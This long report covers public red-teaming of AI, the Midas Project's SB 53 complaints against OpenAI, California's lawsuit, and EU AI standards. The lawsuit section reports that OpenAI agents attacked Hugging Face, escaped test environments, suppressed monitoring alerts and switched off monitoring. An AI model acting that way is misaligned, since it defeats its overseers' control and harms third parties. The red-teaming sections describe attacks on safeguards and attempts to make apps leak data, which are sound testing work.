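NIST also tested the applications with fixed lists of prompts and with people using them normally. On its ten-point scale of risk, one travel application scored 0.7 with the fixed prompts and 2.9 with the red teamers, but one meal planner scored 6.3 with the fixed prompts and 3.4 with the red teamers. The two methods evidently revealed different problems, though the pilot included too few applications to show how general this is. In 111 of 741 initial assessments, NIST's annotators could not decide whether an application had broken its rules.

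High scorers from the online round went on to a two-day exercise in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. About 40 testers found 139 new ways to get past the safeguards of AI systems, but the government never published the results, reportedly for political reasons, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirmed that the report had never come out and pointed to the change of US administration in January 2025. The public learned of the findings from a Wired article in August 2025. Kennedy and colleagues still refer to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". NIST kept the general method and now lists a planning manual for evaluations of this type, but the sponsor was free to withhold the findings that the Arlington testers had given up two days to produce.

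Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has published the results of a test it ran with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. It brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and over 300 others took part online. The specialists wrote to four models as ordinary users would, in English and a regional language, and looked for stereotypes. In half a day they collected 1,335 biased answers, 86% of them after a single message, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. The report's summary gives a figure of about 30 per person, but 1,335 divided by 54 is about 25.

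Regional languages accounted for 69% of the biased answers. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the figure. The testers may have written more in the language they knew best.

A second exercise in January 2026 produced better evidence, because the organisers measured the share of attempts that succeeded. More than 80 testers from 14 countries had three hours to make simulated applications leak hidden data. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts their attacks into four types. The regional-language applications failed more often than the English ones against two types (59% of attempts compared with 48% for one, and 53% compared with 22% for the other). Against a third type they failed more often by only one percentage point, and against the fourth the English applications failed more often (38% compared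 with 26%). IMDA's statement that regional-language applications were more vulnerable to most types of attack is true only if the one-point difference is counted.

Research institutes nominated the 2026 testers, many of whom were probably experts paid by their employers. Members of the public now have a better chance of testing models in online competitions. In 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK's AI Security Institute, in which contestants attacked AI agents for a share of $171,800. AI companies sponsored it, and the institute helped fund and judge it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also worked with Gray Swan on a large competition, which it describes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Contestants in these events are unpaid unless they win.

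### Company teams and government institutes

Professional testers have had access to models before release, when a developer can still retrain a model or hold it back, and no public event has matched this. Professional testers also have more time. A contestant at DEF CON in 2023 had 50 minutes, while METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI.

Testing for some dangers also requires specialists. CyberScoop reports that US and UK government institutes have studied ChatGPT's cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and that OpenAI says its work with NIST yielded insights about two new vulnerabilities. A conference crowd could not safely test the chemical and biological capabilities. Few attendees could tell a working recipe for a pathogen from nonsense, and organisers would not want to give a working recipe to those who could.

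Whether testing should be secret is harder to judge. The organisers of the 2023 event accept that security sometimes requires it, and McGregor and colleagues note that publishing a flaw can help attackers until the developer fixes it. But when a company tests in private, it also decides what counts as a failure and whether anyone hears about it. The Arlington exercise had the same weakness, even though outsiders did the testing.

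Public events are also hard to repeat. A company can run the same prompts on every new version of a model, but a new crowd will try different things, so a better score may only mean that the crowd was less skilled. Organisers can avoid this by turning the crowd's successful attacks into a fixed test. IMDA planned to do so with its 2024 data, partly because human testing is expensive. The attacks from Gray Swan's competition became a benchmark that its maintainers keep private and update through further competitions, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Keeping it private stops developers from training their models to pass, but also prevents outsiders from checking it.

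Professional testing may not be much broader than public testing. The 2023 event covered only text, a limitation noted in *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). But 12 of the 15 people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of professional red teaming, also worked mainly on models that produce text.

### What a varied public finds

Chowdhury supports public testing because she thinks professionals miss what she calls "embedded harms", such as biased assumptions and false claims. In *Meet the hackers who are trying to make AI go rogue*, she says that professional red teams tend to be "overwhelmingly white and male" and that a more varied group will notice other things. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes how one contestant in 2023, Carlos Moreno, used his session to see how students in his home state of Oklahoma might use chatbots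 to navigate conflicts over the teaching of history, the subject of a new state law. A company's test plan probably wouldn't include that question.

The 2023 data give this argument only weak support. An event at a hacker conference mostly attracts people who enjoy hacking, even if others are welcome. Contestants had 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number, but only 414 about whether a model behaved worse in another language and 191 about unequal treatment of majority and minority groups. At the OLMo event, most reports were about getting past safeguards, and McGregor and colleagues think the panel coped with the workload partly because the hackers had such similar backgrounds.

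Singapore's evidence is better. Before the 2024 exercise, testers from each country chose the biases that mattered most there. India's testers added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, neither of which was among the exercise's nine standard categories. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) argues that ordinary model development is more likely to miss latent biases like these, leaving users to encounter them. In 2026, Vietnamese testers finished their easy tasks within half an hour, then found that the same approach didn't work in Malay. A developer could not have found the weakness in Vietnamese by testing in Malay, let alone English.

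But these testers were mostly academics and other specialists. They had knowledge of a place and its language that a typical company team lacks. A company could hire people with that knowledge, so the exercises don't show that testers must be volunteers or members of the public. Having professionals and a varied public test the same model for the same number of hours would settle much of this, but nobody seems to have tried it.

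### Legal risk and where to send a report

At an organised event, the developer has agreed to let people attack its model, but someone who tries the same thing at home usually breaks the company's terms of service. The company could close the account or sue, and in the United States it's unsettled whether tricking a chatbot can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. An employee who tests models can ask the employer's lawyers, while an unpaid tester who is unsure will often stop.

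If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a well-meaning tester may commit a crime by keeping the image, even as proof. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on such material.

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and others proposed two remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. One is a safe harbour, a commitment not to punish people who test in good faith and follow set rules. The other is a common channel for flaw reports.

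Conventional security researchers already have a partial safe harbour. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the hacking law. That change took a long time. In *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas*, Whittaker (2026) recommends a talk by the former prosecutor Leonard Bailey on more than a decade of reform efforts. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a tester looking for racial bias can't be sure that the work counts as security research.

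The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators who test responsibly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. The promise appears in a passage about evaluators to whom a company has given access, so it may not protect people who test models on their own initiative. In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues still called safe harbour protections "essential" and listed researchers' liability among the unsolved problems, which suggests that researchers still have no general protection.

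The common channel for reporting flaws has made more progress. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know where to report a flaw. Forms for the 12 systems ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three let people report anonymously. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, but their rules on what qualifies can be narrow. Google's programme accepts three of the four types of prompt attack it defines and sends reports of objectionable content elsewhere. There is little sign that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

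FLARE-AI, the system the team built in response, has one form with six required questions. The tester answers whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it, then sees only the questions that apply. The tester can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the system, and several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving reports through it. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it doesn't file reports with regulators such as the EU AI Office.

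### Free labour

One objection to public red teaming is that it gives rich companies free work and good publicity. If each contestant at DEF CON in 2023 used one full session, the companies received about 1,870 hours of testing. NVIDIA donated the prizes, which were worth $13,500. The companies also got conversations they could use to improve their products, and the White House praised them for taking part. The work can also be unpleasant. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study whose participants came from groups targeted by stereotypes, describes red teaming as labour that repeatedly exposes people to harmful output.

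The organisers reply that the alternative is worse, because without outside testing developers define what a safe model is and then check their own work. Kennedy and colleagues add that public exercises help small companies that can't afford red teams, and give the people who will live with AI some say in what it should and shouldn't do. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) also describes these events as a useful way for people to learn how AI systems fail, which benefits them whatever the company does. The organisers have never presented public testing as a replacement for other safeguards.

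This is a good defence of events whose results the public can see and use. It works for OLMo, where anyone could compare the documentation before and after, and fairly well for Singapore. It is much weaker for the 2023 event, which kept the companies' results anonymous, and it fails for Arlington. An organiser could meet most of the objection by having each sponsor agree beforehand to publish named results on a set date.

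The other part of the objection is pay, and here the organisers' position has changed. Humane Intelligence now offers red-teaming events as a paid service. Chowdhury stepped down as its chief executive in 2025 and formed a company with the same name, while the non-profit is raising money to continue, according to Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones*. Both moves are reasonable, since somebody has to pay for the software and staff. But when a client pays for an event, it's hard to see why the testers alone should work for free.

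## The Midas Project and California's AI safety law

The Midas Project, a small American watchdog, compares what AI companies have promised about safety with what they publish when they release a model, and tells the press about the gaps. It needs only documents that anyone can download. In 2026 it twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI denied both accusations. California's attorney general sued OpenAI that November, but over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and under much older laws.

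### One salary and a year's money

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project in 2024 after working at the Humane League and the Good Food Institute, two non-profits in the animal movement. Animal campaigners have often publicly embarrassed one company at a time until it adopted a better policy. Johnston thought almost nobody was doing this to AI companies over catastrophic risks.

According to a fundraising appeal apparently from late 2024, the Midas Project had started that summer on less than $25,000 and the help of volunteers. When it wrote the appeal, Johnston was the only full-time employee, and the group had about $50,000 in the bank, enough for roughly a year. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Johnston wanted another $119,000 to hire a second leader and a campaigner, and to pay somebody to improve the group's home-made websites. The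 group still had one employee in October 2025, though it may have grown since.

Volunteers are most visible in the Midas Project's campaigns. Its first target was Cognition, a start-up that builds AI agents for writing software and had told the public almost nothing about safety. The group asked supporters to press Cognition for a policy on testing its products for dangerous abilities, and suggested five ways to help. It also built an online platform for this kind of activism, which had about 60 users. Cognition responded with an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for customers, instead of the testing policy the campaign had asked for. Johnston conceded that the result was weak and that the group had no strong record of changing how companies behave.

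The Midas Project also invites the public to apply to join, but it's unclear how much unpaid people contributed to the accusations against OpenAI. Comparing long technical documents within days of a release suits a paid employee better than a crowd, and Johnston, whose salary comes from donations, explained both accusations to reporters.

The Midas Project takes no money from companies in the industries it monitors or from their leaders. This protects it against the most obvious kind of capture, though it seems to use its own judgement about gifts from a company's investors or ordinary staff. METR, by contrast, accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its Hugging Face investigation. But The Midas Project's independence limits its funding. Johnston had heard that some institutional funders found such adversarial work hard to support because of the reputational and legal risk, so small gifts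 from individuals mattered a great deal.

### Turning promises into law

The group's best-known tool is its Seoul Commitment Tracker. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies made voluntary promises, which are listed in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to publish a safety framework. The tracker compares these frameworks with the promises and rates every company. In February 2025 the Midas Project announced that companies had fallen short of their promises, but it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

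Professionals already did part of this work. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the frameworks that companies have published, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NAVER in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The Midas Project, which has no access to companies to lose, adds a verdict on each company in its tracker. METR would find it awkward to do the same because it needs companies to let it in again.

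A bad rating could embarrass a company but had no legal consequences. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned some of the same promises into legal duties. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a large developer's framework must explain how the company draws on national and international standards, tests whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, and uses internal governance to make sure its staff follow the framework. The company must review the framework every year. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, and it may not make misleading statements about its compliance.

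SB 53 lets each developer decide how much risk is too much. A developer can set strict or loose limits and change them later as long as it publishes the change, but it may not announce one policy and follow another. The penalty rises with the seriousness of the violation, up to $1 million. Only the attorney general can bring a case, so a watchdog that finds a breach has to persuade either the public or the attorney general, who is not required to respond.

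*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends this design. Because legislating early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed, SB 53 trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another works for the California agency that receives incident reports, and a member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI. Even so, Ziosi and colleagues expect California to need much stronger arrangements for evaluating what companies do.

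In an August 2025 letter, while legislators were still debating SB 53, OpenAI (2025) encouraged California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. If California had agreed, OpenAI's signature on the EU code would probably have left the Midas Project with no case under SB 53.

### The coding model and the ambiguous clause

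OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to grade severe risks. OpenAI acknowledges in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the model's safety report, that it had no definitive evidence the model reached this threshold, but it still applied the High rating and the cybersecurity safeguards that go with it.

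The dispute concerned further safeguards that the Preparedness Framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said that OpenAI had rated the model High but didn't appear to have added these safeguards before releasing it. Since SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, the group concluded that the company had probably broken the law.

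OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the clause. It said the extra protection was necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and that the requirement therefore didn't apply. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

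The clause is public, so anyone can argue about what it means. OpenAI is in an uncomfortable position because it wrote the clause and had more than a month after SB 53 took effect to improve it, but explained its meaning only in a report released with the model. Johnston argued that a company should settle such a question before a release. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that worked on SB 53, thought the text wasn't ambiguous, though he had his own quarrel with OpenAI by then and wasn't a neutral reader. A court might accept a company's reasonable reading of its own policy, or it might hold the ambiguity against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts.

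It is much harder to judge from outside whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI based its answer on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to want to see the test results, but it doesn't prove that the new model met OpenAI's definition, because a model can outperform all its rivals and still be unable to work alone for long.

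The allegation therefore showed that OpenAI had published an unclear rule and interpreted it in its own favour, but not that OpenAI had broken it. An investigator with a subpoena could have asked for the autonomy tests, the advisory group's advice and any earlier drafts of the clause, which would show what OpenAI had meant by it. When Nolan asked the attorney general's office about it, the office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

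### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework promises to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means AI systems escaping human direction. For each kind, OpenAI will assign the model a tier from one to three, each with its own precautions.

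OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. The Midas Project found no tier ratings in the safety reports, which had no sections matching the four categories and didn't mention the tier system. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how those practices align with particular legal requirements. In the assessments, OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own.

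This reply works better for some risks than for others. The older Preparedness Framework covers how dangerous Astra is in a cyberattack, even if OpenAI left out the promised tier. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no category for loss of control, so the old assessment can't replace the new one. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports a new set of alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. Those tests are relevant to loss of control, but a company can publish them without committing itself to a tier or to the precautions that a high tier would trigger. The omission also came only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

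The September allegation is stronger than the February one because it depends much less on interpretation. Anyone can search the reports and see that they don't list a tier. OpenAI may still have a defence if its staff assigned tiers privately, since it would then have failed only to publish the assessment. Internal records would quickly show whether they did. OpenAI could also argue that the framework never promised a published tier for each release, although Forlini and Nolan report that the company had committed to publishing risk assessments.

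The May 2026 framework may also make some future complaints harder to win. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and it has put the parts it considers relevant into the newer document. If only the newer document counts for SB 53, OpenAI could argue that a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework isn't legally binding. A complaint like the one from February might then fail before anyone considered what the clause means.

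Watchdogs can find fewer violations at a company that promises less. OpenAI exposed itself to the September allegation by promising a specific rating for every model. A competitor that promised only "appropriate assessment" could release the same model with the same paperwork and be nearly impossible to catch. If watchdogs and prosecutors punish only broken promises, lawyers will advise companies to write vaguer ones. Ratings like those in the Seoul tracker can counter this incentive by marking down frameworks with too little detail, so the group's older and legally weaker method is still useful.

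### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The front page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes. One is California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other covers public nuisances, which include activities that endanger the community at large.

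Bonta opens the complaint with nine paragraphs on the state's case over the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, overlooked signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. These paragraphs don't mention SB 53, the Midas Project, the missing risk tiers or the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 could still have a role in the case, since a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law.

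There is no evidence that the watchdog's allegations led to the suit, and the timing makes the September one an unlikely cause. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, before the Midas Project published its findings on the missing tiers. The office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, which could include SB 53. The February allegation might have made officials more suspicious of OpenAI, but that is speculation.

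Bonta might have preferred the older laws for good reasons. California had decided that the attack didn't meet SB 53's incident-reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing an earlier, broader bill. SB 53's penalties are also small for a company of OpenAI's size, whereas the older laws let the state ask for changes in how OpenAI tests its models. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

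Part of the suit uses the same method as the Midas Project, though the suit doesn't appear to rest on the group's findings. Bonta compares OpenAI's public assurances about secure test environments and constant oversight with what happened, and alleges that the company failed to comply with its internal policies. Some of the evidence is public, and a one-person group could have found it. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

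OpenAI recently admitted to the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Neither The Midas Project nor any other outsider could have worked out this total, the most striking number in the complaint, from safety reports. The reports describe models that OpenAI has decided to release, and many of the worst failures happen in experiments that outsiders never hear about.

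The state's legal power has not yet produced much more than this total. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. METR, which had no legal power but was invited in, received far more material on the same attack. The attorney general can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more, and can demand evidence as the lawsuit proceeds, but that takes time. An invited evaluator may see more within a week than a prosecutor sees in months. However, OpenAI chose what METR could look into, which it can't do with the attorney general.

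OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A court has not yet decided whose description of that cooperation is accurate.

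Bonta's suit is easy to confuse with one that four non-profits filed in the same court a few days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the unfair competition law, but it names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as defendants as well as OpenAI. The Midas Project isn't one of the plaintiffs.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

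In 2025, a year before California demanded documents from OpenAI, the company's lawyers subpoenaed documents from several non-profits, including the Midas Project and Encode, which had both criticised its plans to restructure. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor and had sued over the company's departure from its original non-profit mission.

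Encode had three full-time employees. Sneha Revanur had founded it at 15 and was still in college. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) describes how a sheriff's deputy brought Calvin a subpoena from OpenAI in August 2025 as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53, which the legislature had not yet passed.

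OpenAI subpoenaed both Johnston, at his home in Oklahoma, and the Midas Project. He said the company wanted every text, email and document relating to its governance and investors, in the "broadest sense permitted". In practice, he wrote, this meant a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public with whom the group had discussed the restructuring. He indicated that Musk was not funding him and that he would have told OpenAI so if it had asked.

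Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said the group had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

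Kwon's explanation plausibly accounts for the questions about funding. A company in litigation with a rich competitor can reasonably ask who is paying for the other side's supporters, and Encode had chosen to join the argument in court. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's private messages about a state bill. It explains the demand on the Midas Project even less well, since OpenAI didn't need a list of journalists and former employees to learn who the group's donors were. Some people at OpenAI were also uneasy, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so.

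Encode refused to hand over any documents, on the grounds that Musk didn't fund it. When Calvin told the story in October, OpenAI had not responded. The company may have decided the documents weren't worth pursuing, but by then Calvin had been through what he called the most stressful period of his professional life. A large company's lawyers can draft a subpoena in an afternoon, but dealing with it may take a small group weeks, even if the group never hands over any documents.

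Demands of this kind can also deter sources. The Midas Project can read a safety report on its own, but a former employee might explain which passage matters or which promise the company quietly dropped. That person may stay silent if OpenAI could later obtain the messages. People who volunteer for such a group have even less reason to accept the risk, because they have no employer to pay for a lawyer.

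Insurers reportedly refused to cover the Midas Project after the subpoenas. That could be the most lasting damage, because the group accuses companies of breaking the law, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit against it could use up all its money. Funders who worried about legal risk in 2024 now have a concrete reason to worry. The subpoenas didn't silence the Midas Project, which made both of its SB 53 allegations afterward.

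## Europe's AI standards and who writes them

The EU AI Act leaves much of the detail on high-risk systems to harmonised standards. A committee called JTC 21 writes these in private, whereas the safety framework that OpenAI writes for itself under SB 53 is public. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC created JTC 21 in June 2021, and more than 200 experts had registered with it by January 2025. CEN and CENELEC don't pay them, so most depend on employers to pay for their time. Some of those employers sell the systems that the standards will govern. Other experts come from universities, trade unions and consumer groups, or take part in their own time.

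The Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to examine its training data for possible biases but doesn't list the tests. If a standard named three easy tests and the Commission accepted it, the law would presume that a company that ran them had met the requirement.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The Commission starts the process by sending the standards bodies a request. It sent the first one on AI in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025. The request covers subjects such as data, record-keeping, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months, including what they have done to help small firms and public-interest groups take part.

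The first finished standard, EN 18286, sets out how providers of AI systems should run a quality management system, meaning the internal procedures that keep their products in line with the law. Experts in one of JTC 21's working groups drafted it. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, appoint most of these experts, who work by consensus. Each national body also has a committee that settles its country's position. A French trade unionist who wanted to change a sentence in a standard could therefore join AFNOR's committee or ask AFNOR for a place on JTC 21.

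When a draft is ready, it goes to a public enquiry. The enquiry on prEN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. National bodies had 12 weeks to vote and send comments. Seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status, including the European Trade Union Confederation, could comment but not vote. Members of the public could also comment through their national body.

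A second, formal vote by the national bodies normally follows. But the AI standards were already late, so CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let them skip this vote if the enquiry went well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC called this an exceptional and temporary measure. It would still have hurt anyone who relied on the enquiry to be heard. A consumer group could have reported a serious gap on time and still seen companies start using the standard with the gap in it.

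EN 18286 seems to have had its formal vote after all. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists 11 June 2026 as the date voting closed. At the end of July, CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard had been published and called it the first to support the AI Act.

The Commission reviews a published standard before citing it in the Official Journal. It often hires outside consultants for this, but for AI it chose to use its own staff. In February 2025, about a dozen officials practised by reviewing all the drafts against the consultants' checklist, which covers, among other things, whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether its tests are reproducible. The officials found problems with the drafts' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

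The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the first request to citation. It was finished well after the original deadline of April 2025, but that was fast for this system. CEN-CENELEC's *updated cen cenelec follow up to imco structured dialogue with evp séjourné* cites the Commission's evaluation, which put the average in 2024 at 6.1 years. The Commission had allowed less than two years for standards in a new field, to support a law that legislators were still negotiating. Slow committees deserve some of the blame for the delay, but so does the Commission for setting that deadline.

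The standards for the other main duties on high-risk systems are still unfinished. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Counting the experts

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a Brussels watchdog that investigates corporate lobbying, tried to identify them one by one. In January 2025 it reported finding 143, of whom 55% came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society.

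Before the report came out, Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) asked the European Commission about these proportions. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said the full list had more than 200 names, so CEO had missed at least 57 people.

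The missing members could change the result a lot. If the committee had exactly 200 members and none of the missing 57 worked for a company or consultancy, the corporate share would fall to about 39%. If all of them did, it would rise to about 68%. CEO probably found it easier to identify people who advertise their committee work online, which consultants have an obvious reason to do. But nothing suggests that the missing members were mostly from charities. The 55% figure is a reasonable estimate, given that CEO didn't have access to the membership list.

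In March 2025, a task group within JTC 21 sent members a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up a majority. In the same reply, it said that it held no official statistics on the matter. The reported results are hard to reconcile with the Commission's January 2025 statement that industry was the majority.

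Both counts could be accurate if they were based on different categories. A self-employed consultant might describe herself as independent, while CEO would have put her with the consultancies. The questionnaire results also include only people who answered, and those who care about diversity may have been more willing to answer. Outsiders can't check because the results are behind a login.

A consultant might attend unpaid because she cares about discrimination or wants to sell advice on the standard once it is out, or a client might be paying her to attend. The committee's platform would not distinguish these cases, because the only affiliation it shows is the national body that appointed the expert. CEO therefore wanted consultants to declare their interests and name the clients they represent.

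The number of members is also a poor measure of their influence. An engineer who attends on an employer's time can write the replacement text that a group will accept when it is tired from a long meeting. A volunteer who takes a day's leave to attend may find that the others settled the point the week before. The EU tries to reduce this imbalance by funding StandICT.eu, which helps experts who need money to take part. It has also paid for projects to recruit experts from universities, small firms and public-interest groups.

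The Commission argues that writing standards requires people who know how the systems work, and that companies will be the standards' main users. This is a good reason to include many industry engineers, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know which companies sent them.

CEO also asked about a full meeting of JTC 21 held at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission replied that Ireland's national standards body had hosted the meeting and chosen the venue, and that the University of Bath hosted the next one. Borrowing a meeting room is unlikely to have changed any text, but it shows how much the system relies on companies for things it doesn't pay for itself.

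### The four recognised organisations

EU law gives special status to four organisations that represent interests likely to be missing from a committee of engineers. They are often called Annex III organisations, after the part of the 2012 standardisation regulation that sets the criteria. All four follow JTC 21's work.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU funding a year, for all standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
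|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Seems to follow the work without joining technical discussions |
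| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups |

Together they receive about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover everything from toys to building materials as well as AI. They have paid staff, so their work isn't volunteering. SBS is unusual for a public-interest group because its members are businesses, some of which will be selling AI.

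These organisations can see the drafts, send experts to meetings and propose wording. They can also comment during the public enquiry and give a formal opinion on a draft, but they cannot vote. If ANEC believes a standard would leave consumers unprotected, it can put that on record, but the national bodies can still approve the text.

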